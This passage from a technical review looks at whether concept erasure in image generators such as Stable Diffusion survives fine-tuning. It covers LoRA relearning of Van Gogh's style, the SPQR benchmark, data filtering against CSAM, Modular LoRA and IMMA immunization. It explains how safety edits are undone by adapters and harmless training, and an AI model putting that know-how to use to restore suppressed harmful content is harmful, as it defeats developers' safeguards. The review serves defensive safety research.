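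Low numbers are harder to interpret, because a model that has become worse at drawing in general will also be worse at drawing the erased concept. Models treated with the three methods that resisted the search best (gradient ascent, the task-vector method and STEREO) drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52% to 60% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE. Part of the apparent removal may therefore be general damage to the model.

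A method can also pass one test and fail another. The input search hardly ever succeeded against STEREO, yet the concept reappeared in 21% of the pictures that the original model began and the STEREO model finished. That test is somewhat unfair, since the picture may already contain the object's outline after the first ten steps, but gradient ascent kept the figure to 3% under the same conditions. When the researchers masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and had the models fill the gap, the task-vector model produced a recognisable version of the painting, although the input search had rarely worked against that model.

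In a further test, they added extra random noise during generation and kept the best of several attempts. Without any training or a specially chosen prompt, this sometimes recovered a church where both of their input searches had failed. A failed search therefore does not prove that the concept is gone, because the search may have missed it.

*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports another sign of suppression. When the researchers fine-tuned erased models on other subjects, the outputs of some attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, moved back towards those of the original model.

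These tests don't rank the methods by how well they survive fine-tuning, because whether a concept is still in the weights is a separate question from whether a particular kind of training will bring it back. STEREO was among the most thorough methods in these tests, but Alam and colleagues show it producing harmful images again after fine-tuning on harmless pictures. UCE left the most of the concept behind, but was among the strongest methods in their benchmark.

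### One hundred steps with a rank-4 adapter

The most direct test of LoRA on erased models is in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), which introduces an erasure method called CeFlune. CeFlune compares how a model's layers respond to the concept being erased and to an empty prompt, then retrains only the layers that respond to the concept. Li, Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the erasure, both for CeFlune and for five other methods.

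They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method, froze the resulting weights, and trained a rank-4 adapter on the U-Net's attention layers. The training images were Van Gogh imitations generated with the original model. The erasure rate, which is the share of images in which a classifier does not detect the style, was 0% before erasure.

| Method | Erasure rate before fine-tuning | After 100 steps |
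|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |
| ESD | 90% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| SPM | 53.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| UCE | 43.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |

CeFlune had the best erasure rate at the start, but that rate fell to 6.5% after only 50 steps and eventually to zero. In the same paper, attacks through the model's inputs had the lowest average success rate against CeFlune, so this is another case where resistance to prompts did not carry over to training. The researchers deserve credit for publishing such a bad result for their own method. They suggest that easy recovery could be useful if the reason for erasing a concept no longer applies.

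The results for SPM and UCE are weaker evidence than they seem, because about half of those models' images still looked like Van Gogh before any fine-tuning. The fall for ESD, from 90% to under 20%, is much stronger evidence. The style also counted as present if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top ten predictions, so a faint resemblance could count as a full return.

Still, 100 steps is very few. Ren and colleagues trained their adapters for 1,000 steps to teach a style to a model that had never seen a painting. They weren't looking for the minimum number of steps, and the two studies measured style differently, so the tenfold gap isn't a reliable estimate of $T_{erased}/T_{new}$. The gap does fit the view that these methods mostly suppress a style rather than erase it. It also fits the argument that a small adapter can reverse a low-rank edit, although the style also came back after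 ESD, which does not limit its edit to a low rank.

### Why AdvUnlearn held out

The obvious explanation for AdvUnlearn's result is that the adapter changed only the U-Net, while AdvUnlearn had changed only the text encoder. The encoder was frozen, so it continued to pass the U-Net an altered encoding of "Van Gogh".

But an edit outside the layers the adapter trains can still be undone. ConceptPrune zeroes selected weights in the U-Net's feed-forward layers, which the adapter did not touch either, and the style still came back. A likelier explanation is that AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which runs before the U-Net. In a ConceptPrune model, the U-Net still receives the original encoding of the painter's name, and an adapter in the attention layers can use it to produce the style without the zeroed weights. In an AdvUnlearn model, the U-Net receives an altered encoding. The adapter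 can still teach the U-Net to paint like Van Gogh, but the altered encoding is less help, and 100 steps may be too few.

Two other explanations for AdvUnlearn's resistance to fine-tuning fit the numbers poorly. The first is that it changed the model more. When Li, Liu and colleagues erased parachutes with each method, AdvUnlearn changed about 7 million parameters, under 1% of the model, while ESD changed 816 million, or 76%. The second is that erasing Van Gogh's style with AdvUnlearn did more damage to neighbouring styles. For five other painters, the share of images without the right style rose from 6% to 27% with AdvUnlearn, but it reached 37% with ESD and 39% with ConceptPrune, and neither of those methods resisted fine-tuning.

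*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also supports the idea that the location of an edit matters. In its tests, fine-tuning revived Van Gogh's style in a model erased with ESD-u but not in one erased with ESD-x, the variant that edits only the layers where the prompt comes in. According to the paper, standard fine-tuning can directly reverse ESD-u's edit because it changes the same weights.

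The text encoder is still not a safe place for an edit. Alam and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn fails after harmless fine-tuning, as do some other methods, and many people train the text encoder along with the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues also advertise AdvUnlearn's encoder as a plug-and-play part that developers can move between diffusion models. Users can replace it just as easily, which makes AdvUnlearn more like a detachable filter than an edit spread through the U-Net. Li, Liu and colleagues stopped at 100 steps and did not try adapting the encoder, so their 72.5% applies only to one narrow kind of fine-tuning.

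### Leaving content out of the training data

If erased content comes back this easily, the natural alternative is to filter it out of the training data, which some researchers have called the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025, accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) tests this approach on one of the most serious kinds of misuse. Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training collections that also contain adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. Several large companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

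The researchers first defined what it would mean for a filter to work. They borrowed a device from cryptography, a game between the developer and an adversary. The adversary may adapt the model, or leave it as it is, then chooses a prompt and generates an image. The adversary wins if the image has the properties they wanted. Let $r$ be the chance of winning with one image. The chance of at least one win in $n$ independent attempts is

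$$1-(1-r)^n$$

and $Q$ is the smallest $n$ for which this reaches 95%. If $t_1$ is the time it takes to adapt the model and $t_2$ the time to generate and check one image, the model is secure against that adversary when

$$t_1 + t_2 Q \ge t_{max}$$

where $t_{max}$ is some period long enough to put the adversary off, such as 20 years.

The formula is useful well beyond this case because it shows that a low success rate can offer little protection. If a model produces Van Gogh's style in half of its images, $Q$ is 5. A safety measure that cuts the rate to 1% would look excellent in any of the tables above, but it raises $Q$ to only 299, and a program can generate that many images in an afternoon.

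It also separates the two kinds of release. When people can reach a model only through the developer's website, $t_1$ is usually zero and the developer has to make $Q$ enormous. When people have the weights, $Q$ hardly matters if fine-tuning is quick, so the developer needs $t_1$ to be close to what it takes to train a model from scratch. Creţu and colleagues point out that existing adaptation methods fall far short of that.

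Next they checked whether anyone can filter images of children out of a large collection. They compared more than 20 automatic detectors, which used the pictures, the captions or both. The best found 93.9% of the images of children in one collection, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children. On a second collection, the best combination found 92.4% and wrongly flagged 13.3%. In a commercial training set of billions of images, missing 6% of the images of children leaves millions of them in the data.

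They then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using a harmless stand-in for the prohibited content, and had human raters judge the images. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but not by enough to count as secure, and fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difficulty. Filtering also had side effects, such as making one model worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds have children in them.

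A perfect filter might still work. To test this, the researchers chose a cartoon creature that the model could not have seen, because it first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. No prompt they tried made the model draw it. After LoRA fine-tuning, the model drew the creature and could place it in new scenes. The creature's name contains the Spanish word for kitten, which might have given the model a hint, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got about the same result. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

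"None" is fair under their definition, which measures time, but filtering does change what a user has to supply. If a style was only suppressed, most of the knowledge is already in the model, whereas a style the model never learned has to come entirely from the user's examples. That is easy for Van Gogh, whose paintings are all over the internet. It might be slightly harder for a painter with few published works, though Ren and colleagues needed only 9 paintings for some artists. They also conclude that if a few pictures are enough to copy a style, restricting the training data may not be enough to protect it.

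### When the original model is already public

An attacker would gain nothing by undoing the erasure in these experiments, because the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 can still be downloaded and still produces Van Gogh imitations. Li, Liu and colleagues used the original to make their training pictures. Erasure offers protection only when the developer keeps the unedited model private.

That difference could affect the speed of recovery as well as its value. The original model's weights reproduce its own pictures best, so training an erased model on those pictures may lead it directly back towards its old state. If the original were not public, someone would have to collect and caption real pictures instead. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that this would work for painting styles, but it might take more than 100 steps.

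How quickly one kind of content returns also may not predict how quickly another will. *Projected Gradient Unlearning* found that golf balls returned sooner than Van Gogh's style after the same erasure method, and suggests that a model stores an object in fewer places than a style. Explicit or violent content differs from both because it takes many forms and can appear in a picture when the prompt does not mention it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested only objects and styles, and name violence as an example of the abstract concepts they did not study. Alam and colleagues measured nudity and violence directly, in models that people had fine-tuned without intending to bring either back.

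## Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune an image generator want it to draw something new and have no interest in what its developers suppressed. Alam and colleagues call such a person an "unintentional attacker". This person trains the model on harmless pictures with an ordinary method, and may not know that anything was erased from it. Often the attacker is a company adapting a model for a customer, such as a museum that wants pictures in the style of classical sculpture. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, point to firms that sell fine-tuning as a service. Such a firm can filter every picture its customers upload and still end up with a less safe model.

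Their mildest example involves artists' signatures. They trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for FLUX on unsigned cartoon pictures. When test prompts asked for a signature, 3% of FLUX's pictures had one before the training and 25% did afterwards. FLUX must have learned to draw signatures earlier, because the new training pictures had none. Its developers have not published how they aligned it, so the training may have undone a deliberate safety measure or only some general tuning for image quality.

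### Harmless pictures of related things

Some fine-tuning falls between this case and deliberate relearning, because the training pictures are harmless but close in subject to what the developers erased. In one test in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) erased golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on ten related subjects in turn, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They used a classifier to remove any training picture that contained a golf ball. In another test, they erased Van Gogh's style, and the ten subjects were other styles, such as Impressionism and Cubism.

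The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The original model's share was 98% in both cases.

| Method | Golf ball, before | Golf ball, after | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0% | 54% | 8% | 44% |
| SalUn | 0% | 46% | 15% | 70% |
| SPM | 29% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| UCE | 1% | 11% | 31% | 53% |
| Receler | 0% | 4% | 0% | 13% |

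A museum that fine-tuned the ESD-u model on Impressionist paintings could therefore restore Van Gogh's style without training on any of his paintings. Receler, another erasure method, resisted best on both concepts, but on nudity the share rose from 0% to 61%. For MACE, it rose from 16% to 70%. The nudity test used only 20 prompts, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. A method that keeps golf balls erased may still fail on nudity, the content developers worry about most.

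*The Illusion of Unlearning* cannot show whether the closest subjects caused most of the damage, because the model was trained on all ten in sequence, so the later subjects also came after more training. The supplement also describes the order in two contradictory ways.

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect with LoRA. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained an adapter for 1,000 steps on pictures of ten other celebrities. In a second test, they erased three kinds of object and trained on others, such as roses and lobsters. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased person or object.

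| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 19% | 99% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% | 83% | 91% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 3% |

Erasure failed almost completely with ESD. It barely changed with UCE, although the UCE result comes from full fine-tuning, which should be the harder test. When the researchers fine-tuned the UCE model with LoRA instead, they found no sign that the celebrities had returned.

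These results also depended on the concept. Iron Man, a single erased film character, came back in only 10% of the ESD model's images. For violence, hate and similar content, UCE's score barely changed (65% before fine-tuning and 67% after), mainly because UCE had removed so little of this content to begin with.

### The SPQR benchmark

SPQR is the broadest test of harmless fine-tuning. Its letters stand for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. Alam and colleagues took eleven safety methods, including all eight described earlier, and fine-tuned each protected model in three ways:

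- a LoRA adapter, trained for 1 to 3 epochs (passes through the training data)
- the cross-attention layers alone, for 3 to 8 epochs
- the whole U-Net, for 10 to 20 epochs

The main tests used about 5,000 ordinary photographs with captions. Afterwards the researchers gave each model prompts that tend to produce harmful images and compared its output with what it had produced before. The robustness score is

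$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}}$$

where $\Delta h$ is the rise in the percentage of harmful images. If nothing changes, $R$ is 0.5. A rise of one percentage point gives 0.27, and a rise of five gives less than 0.01, so the score can hardly tell a small slip from a collapse.

| Method | Full fine-tuning | Cross-attention only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
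| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |

These numbers seem inconsistent with the formula. Any score above 0.5 means that the model became safer, so full fine-tuning would have improved seven of the eleven methods, which is not how the paper describes its results. Some scores also look impossible. SalUn's safety score before fine-tuning was 0.998, meaning 0.2% of its images were harmful. That share cannot fall by more than 0.2 percentage points, so $R$ cannot exceed 0.55, yet the paper reports 0.726 and 1.000. Measuring harm as a fraction instead of a percentage doesn't resolve this, since $R$ would then have to lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Perhaps the safety and robustness scores come from different prompts. Until someone explains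 the discrepancy, $R$ is best used only to rank methods, not to calculate the percentage of harmful images.

The ranking is fairly stable. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, lowered the scores smoothly but didn't change the order of the methods tested. UCE also beat ESD on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

The loss of safety depended heavily on the type of harmless data. With full fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, ESD's average score fell from 0.684 to 0.291 and UCE's from 0.942 to 0.571. Artistic and medical pictures did much less damage to most of the weaker methods, and STEREO's score rose from 0.383 to 0.826. A company that adapts a model for Hindi speakers may therefore take a bigger risk than one that adapts it for radiologists, even if neither has objectionable pictures in its data.

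The company would not notice this loss of safety if it checked only the quality of the pictures and how well they matched their prompts. After fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs, FID (where lower is better) fell for all eleven methods, by 57 points for AdvUnlearn and 15 for STEREO. The match between prompts and pictures improved or stayed the same.

### Is LoRA gentler than full fine-tuning?

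Alam and colleagues conclude that LoRA generally does less damage to safety. They argue that an adapter makes a small change in a few directions, and that training it on harmless pictures is unlikely to alter the features that keep the model safe. STEREO's scores of 0.383 and 0.923 are the best evidence for this.

But the comparison is unfair because the full fine-tuning runs made between 3 and 20 times as many passes through the data as the LoRA runs. The listed learning rate was also the same for both, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. The LoRA models may have stayed safer only because they had learned less.

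LoRA also scored higher than full fine-tuning for only six of the eleven methods. It scored lower for four and the same for RECE. For seven methods, training only the cross-attention layers was less safe than training the whole U-Net. If changing less of the model protected it, training only those layers should have been safer, especially over fewer epochs.

Other studies disagree with one another, which may be partly because of how the developer built the safety measure. Kim and colleagues made two versions of an ESD model, one with the safety measure trained into the model's own weights and the other with it trained as a LoRA adapter. They then fine-tuned both on harmless cartoon pictures and measured the share of unsafe images, which was 74% for the original Stable Diffusion.

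| How ESD was applied | How the model was fine-tuned | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Full | LoRA | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% | 20.0% |

The first two rows support the claim that LoRA does less damage to safety, but the third row shows the greatest loss of safety in the table. This may be because the safety edit had a low rank in that case, so a second adapter could cancel most of it, but Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

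The effect of fine-tuning may also depend on the kind of prompt. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li and colleagues erased guns from models and then fine-tuned them on four pictures of a dog. For ESD, the success rate for producing a gun with ordinary prompts rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth, but only to 6% after LoRA. With one kind of adversarial prompt, it rose from 20% to 51% after DreamBooth and 60% after LoRA. With another kind, it fell after both, so the pattern is far from certain. Still, a model that looks safe on ordinary prompts after LoRA training may have become easier to attack.

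These results do not support a general rule that LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning. In *Unstable Unlearning*, 1,000 steps of LoRA brought back nearly everything ESD had erased, but in SPQR, ESD was one of the methods that LoRA seemed not to undo. The two studies used different training data, training lengths and erased concepts. Nobody has yet compared LoRA and full fine-tuning after both have learned the new task equally well, which is the comparison a company would need.

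### Counting unsafe images by hand

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on about 1,200 cartoon pictures. They tried full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. Each model produced one image for each of 50 risky prompts, and people judged the images instead of automatic classifiers. The researchers left Stable Diffusion's own safety filter on, so some images came out black.

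| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| After UCE | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| UCE, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| UCE, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| UCE, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

He et al. conclude that edits generally do not survive fine-tuning. The number of unsafe images did rise in all three cases, but the filter may have blacked out more of the UCE model's unsafe images than of the fine-tuned models'. If every black image counts as unsafe, the original model has 18 unsafe images, the UCE model 9, and the fine-tuned models 8 (full), 15 (LoRA) and 5 (DoRA). On that count, only LoRA undid the edit. The filter also blacks out some safe images, so the true numbers probably lie between the two counts, and LoRA has the most unsafe images of the three fine-tuning methods on both.

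That is the opposite of what SPQR found for most methods, although UCE also did worse under LoRA in SPQR. With only 50 prompts, a few different images would change the result. The study also contradicts itself about where the adapters were placed. According to the main text, they were only in the text encoder, but according to the supplement, the text encoder was frozen.

The effect was smaller in a similar test on FLUX. UCE cut the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning raised it to 7.

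The researchers also used UCE to reduce gender stereotypes, such as showing nearly every CEO as a man. They scored the gender imbalance for each of six occupations from 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone is of the same sex). The average was 0.77 for the original model and 0.55 after UCE. It was then 0.61 after full fine-tuning, 0.59 after DreamBooth, 0.55 after DoRA and 0.49 after LoRA. Most of the improvement therefore survived fine-tuning, and LoRA reduced the imbalance further.

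He and colleagues nevertheless describe all four as weakening the edit, because they counted any change as a loss. The largest change they counted this way was for teachers under LoRA, where the score moved much closer to balance, from 0.53 to 0.24. DreamBooth changed the results least, but in this study it trained only a new word and left the rest of the model frozen.

### Why unrelated pictures can matter

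Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on pictures of cartoon characters can bring back nudity because an adapter trained on a protected model partly learns the reverse of the protection. When they subtracted such an adapter from the original Stable Diffusion, the model produced less nudity. They also trained two adapters on the same five pictures of sneakers, one with the safety measure attached and one without, and added each to the unprotected original. The model produced 62% harmful images with the first adapter and 32% with the second, a difference that must come from the safety measure because the training pictures were the same.

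Unsafe images appeared earlier in training than the cartoon style, which also fits this explanation. With small training sets, safety worsened early and then levelled off, while with larger ones it kept worsening. Stopping early therefore doesn't guarantee safety, which is another reason to be careful with SPQR's short LoRA runs. In one UCE model, however, He and colleagues saw the new style appear at about the same time as the unsafe content.

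Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for an explanation in a much simpler model. Its noisy input $x_t$ is a weighted sum of the clean picture, with weight $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and random noise, with weight $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. A single matrix $W$ estimates the noise as $Wx_t$. Erasure sets $W$ to zero along certain directions. They argue that the concept starts to return whenever the training signal overlaps with those directions, even slightly. In this model some overlap is unavoidable. Along the erased directions, the gradient of the training loss is

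$$-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P$$

where $P$ is the projection onto those directions. The pictures do not appear in this expression. Random noise has a component in every direction, so any training data at all will push $W$ away from zero there.

But a change along the erased directions need not bring back the concept. If the new pictures never vary along one of these directions, the best $W$ removes everything in that direction as noise, which would keep the concept out. The mathematical model also has no prompts. It explains why harmless training disturbs an erased image model, but not why the old content returns.

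A similar calculation suggests why UCE holds up well, even though its edits have such a low rank. UCE changes how the cross-attention matrices respond to particular words. When ordinary training adjusts one of those matrices, each step adds terms of the form $g_i c_i^T$, where $c_i$ is the vector for a word in a caption and $g_i$ is a correction. For an erased word with vector $f$, the effect on the output is

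$$\sum_i g_i\,(c_i^T f)$$

If no caption contains anything like the erased word, each $c_i^T f$ is small and the edit survives. ESD-u instead changes layers used to draw every picture, so fine-tuning on harmless pictures changes them directly. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. Training on other painting styles restored some of Van Gogh's style in the UCE model, as the hypothesis predicts, but training on golf clubs and golf tees did little to restore golf balls.

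### The puzzle of AdvUnlearn

AdvUnlearn had the lowest LoRA score of the eleven methods in SPQR, but it resisted retraining far better than any other method when researchers deliberately trained erased models on Van Gogh imitations. This difference has several possible explanations, but no study has tested them.

Alam and colleagues may have trained the text encoder, the only part of the model that AdvUnlearn changes. Their main text says the LoRA adapters covered it, but their supplement lists only attention layers in the U-Net. If the main text is right, the adapters could reverse AdvUnlearn's edit directly, which was not possible in the Van Gogh test. That cannot be the whole explanation, because AdvUnlearn also did badly under full fine-tuning, which the supplement says was limited to the U-Net.

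Another possibility is that the U-Net learned to interpret the altered encoder's output. AdvUnlearn changes how the encoder represents many ordinary words, which probably explains why its pictures were worse before fine-tuning. Thousands of varied captions could train the U-Net to interpret the new encodings, including those for people and bodies. A hundred steps on imitations of one painter would train it much less. The large gain in picture quality after fine-tuning fits this idea. But SalUn's quality improved almost as much (by 54 FID points) and it stayed near the top of the ranking, so better pictures do not always come with worse safety.

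The type of content could also matter. A prompt for Van Gogh's style has to name him or describe his work, so an altered encoder is well suited to blocking it. The encoder is less able to block violence and nudity, which can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

The two results may not conflict. In the Van Gogh test, AdvUnlearn's erasure rate fell by about 20 percentage points, which looked good only because the other methods lost far more. If SPQR's formula is taken at face value, an $R$ of 0.087 corresponds to a rise of 2.4 points in harmful images. AdvUnlearn could therefore have lost less in SPQR's test, where it came last, than in the Van Gogh test.

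### What the person doing the fine-tuning can do

A company that controls its own training can use Modular LoRA, which Kim and colleagues designed to stop the new adapter from learning the reverse of the protection. Normally the safety measure is already in the model when fine-tuning begins, and the result is

$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W_{safe} + \Delta W_{ft}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model, $\Delta W_{safe}$ the safety measure, and $\Delta W_{ft}$ the adapter for the new task. Modular LoRA changes the order of the work:

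1. The company trains the safety measure as a separate LoRA adapter and leaves the original weights alone.
2. It detaches that adapter.
3. It trains a second adapter for the new task on the original, unprotected model.
4. It attaches both adapters before anyone uses the model.

The final model is again a sum of three parts, but the new adapter was trained without the safety measure, so nothing in its training pushed it to counteract that measure.

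The table gives averages over three sets of cartoon pictures. SDD is an erasure method similar to ESD.

| Safety method and content | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary LoRA | With Modular LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD, nudity | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| ESD, other harmful content | 41.4% | 66.6% | 48.7% |

Modular LoRA kept most of the protection each model started with, and the new adapters copied their subjects about as well as full fine-tuning did. It also kept Van Gogh's style out of the images. But it can't improve on a weak safety measure, and nearly half of the images in the last row were still harmful. Two separately trained adapters also aren't guaranteed to work well together. Kim and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and call it an intermediate solution.

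Two methods for language models are also meant to keep an adapter from damaging safety. Safe LoRA compares a model's weights before and after safety training and uses the difference to estimate which directions are safe. After fine-tuning, it projects the adapter onto those directions in any layer where the adapter deviates too far from them. SaLoRA works during fine-tuning, using a fixed matrix to stop the adapter from changing the model's output along directions linked to safe responses.

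Safe LoRA and SaLoRA were both tested on language models, and none of the image studies discussed here uses either. Safe LoRA might not transfer well to image models. If UCE erases a concept with a rank-1 edit, the difference between the original and edited weights has only one output direction. Projecting an adapter onto that direction would remove most of what the adapter had learned, but it would not change an adapter that exactly reversed the edit. SaLoRA blocks the sensitive directions instead, which seems better suited to concept erasure, but someone would first have to find those directions in an image model.

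A simpler option is to apply the safety measure again after fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues tried this with three methods and recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN, one of the weakest methods in the benchmark. They did not report how much of the newly learned material the models kept. With any method, a company needs to repeat its safety tests on the finished model, since it can't detect a problem from picture quality.

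All of these defences work only if whoever does the training cooperates. A firm that keeps the weights on its own servers can enforce the defences for every customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore them, and most hobbyists will never have heard of these methods. Modular LoRA is particularly unsuited to open release, because users would need the original, unprotected model.

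Suriyakumar and colleagues ask but do not answer who is responsible when a well-meaning user brings back content that a developer had tried to remove. The developer's last chance to prevent this is before release, by making the weights harder to retrain.

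## Weights changed before release to resist fine-tuning

To immunize a model, the developer adjusts its weights before release to try to make later fine-tuning towards a chosen harmful use work badly. Developers usually combine this with concept erasure, which changes what the model draws at release. For example, a developer removes Van Gogh's style, then tries to make it hard to put back. Unlike Modular LoRA, immunization doesn't need the cooperation of the person doing the fine-tuning.

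Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, set out three demands that an immunized model should meet:

- It does its ordinary work as well as the original model.
- Nobody can turn it into a useful harmful model by any feasible kind of fine-tuning.
- People can still fine-tune it for harmless purposes, ideally as well as they could fine-tune the original.

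Each demand is easy to meet if the developer ignores the others. An unprotected model meets the first and third, and a model so damaged that it produces only noise comes close to meeting the second. Meeting all three is hard because harmful and harmless fine-tuning use the same procedure on different pictures. Experiments also cannot confirm that a model meets the second demand, since they can only show that particular attempts failed.

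### Training against a simulated attacker

Most immunization methods pit the developer against a simulated attacker, usually someone with a LoRA adapter. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, an early method for image generators that they presented at the ECCV conference in 2024, write the contest as an objective with two levels:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_d;\,\theta,\phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\, L(x_a;\,\theta,\phi)$$

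$\theta$ is the set of weights the developer will release, and $\phi$ is whatever the attacker trains, such as the adapter's two thin matrices. $L$ is the usual error in estimating noise, measured on pictures of the harmful concept. The attacker trains on one batch, $x_a$, and the developer checks the result on another, $x_d$. The right-hand side is ordinary fine-tuning, where the attacker minimizes the error. The left-hand side is the developer's search for weights that leave the error large even after the attacker has finished.

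Solving this exactly would mean running a complete fine-tuning job for every small change to the weights. IMMA approximates it by alternating between the two sides:

1. The simulated attacker takes one training step towards the concept.
2. The developer's program changes the model's cross-attention layers to raise the error that remains after that step.
3. The attacker takes another step, starting from the adapter it has already trained, and the cycle repeats.

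When Zheng and Yeh reset the partly trained adapter each round instead of carrying it over, fine-tuning could still teach the finished model the concept. This is probably because an adapter with only one step of training is too weak an attack to train the model against.

A little calculus shows what the developer is looking for. If the attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ down a slope with gradient $g$, the error afterwards is about

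$$L - \eta\,\|g\|^2$$

The developer can keep this high by making the starting error $L$ large or by flattening the slope that the attacker's training follows. But the estimate holds only near the starting point, so it can't be relied on if the attacker trains for a long time or in a different direction.

Zheng and Yeh tried raising the model's error on the harmful concept without simulating an attacker. The model then produced poor pictures when they fine-tuned it on an unrelated subject, so this is not a good substitute for simulating one.

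### How much protection is a score of 17.6?

To measure protection, Zheng and Yeh fine-tune two models in the same way, one immunized and one not, and compare each model's pictures with reference pictures of the concept. The similarity gap ratio (SGR) is the percentage by which immunization lowers the similarity:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{M_{without}-M_{with}}{M_{without}}\times 100$$

If the unprotected model's imitations of Van Gogh have a similarity of 0.60 to the reference pictures and the immunized model's have 0.50, the SGR is 0.10 divided by 0.60, or 16.7%. A score of zero means immunization made no difference, and a negative score means the immunized model learned the concept better than the unprotected one.

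Three similarity measures are common. CLIP compares the general content of two pictures, DINO is an image encoder that picks up more detail about a particular subject, and LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person (researchers subtract it from one to get a similarity). The SGR depends heavily on which measure is used. For Van Gogh's style, relearned with LoRA after ESD had erased it, Zheng and Yeh reported an SGR of 17.6 by LPIPS, 18.4 by DINO and 4.8 by CLIP. Their three figures average 13.6, while Li, Wang and colleagues got an average of 17.6 when they repeated the test.

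A score of 17.6 is a modest reduction. The fine-tuned model's pictures keep over 82% of their similarity to the style the developer wanted to block, even when the attacker behaves exactly as the developer assumed.

SGR can also make a protection look weaker than it is, as it does in IMMA's results on objects. The percentages in the table below are the share of images in which a classifier recognised an object. The SGR column averages the three similarity measures.

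| Erased object | Relearned without IMMA | Relearned with IMMA | Other objects before IMMA | Other objects after IMMA | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 80.2% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 57.6% | 15.1 |
| Parachute | 91.0% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 58.9% | 46.3 |
| Church | 73.4% | 11.8% | 82.3% | 70.0% | 12.3 |
| Garbage truck | 40.8% | 7.6% | 63.8% | 25.5% | 10.9 |
| Average of ten | 45.5% | 2.2% | 70.6% | 49.3% | 25.5 |

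The SGR for French horns was only slightly higher than for Van Gogh's style, which averaged 13.6 in the same paper, yet IMMA almost completely stopped the model from relearning French horns. An SGR can be low despite strong protection partly because two unrelated pictures rarely have a similarity of zero. If the erased model's pictures already scored 0.45 before fine-tuning, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 would wipe out two-thirds of the attacker's gain. If they started at 0.20, the same fall would wipe out only a quarter. An SGR is therefore hard to interpret without the similarity score from before fine-tuning.

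Zheng and Yeh showed 30 participants pairs of pictures, one from the protected model and one from the unprotected model, after both had been fine-tuned. All 30 chose the unprotected model's pictures as closer to the reference in content and quality. However, this comparison doesn't measure how good the protected model's pictures were.

IMMA also made the model worse at drawing other objects. Recognition of the other nine objects fell by 21 percentage points on average, and immunizing a model against garbage trucks removed more than half of its ability to draw the rest. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation. The immunized model therefore fails the first of the three demands above, and part of its resistance may come from the same kind of general damage that complicated the tests of what erasure removes.

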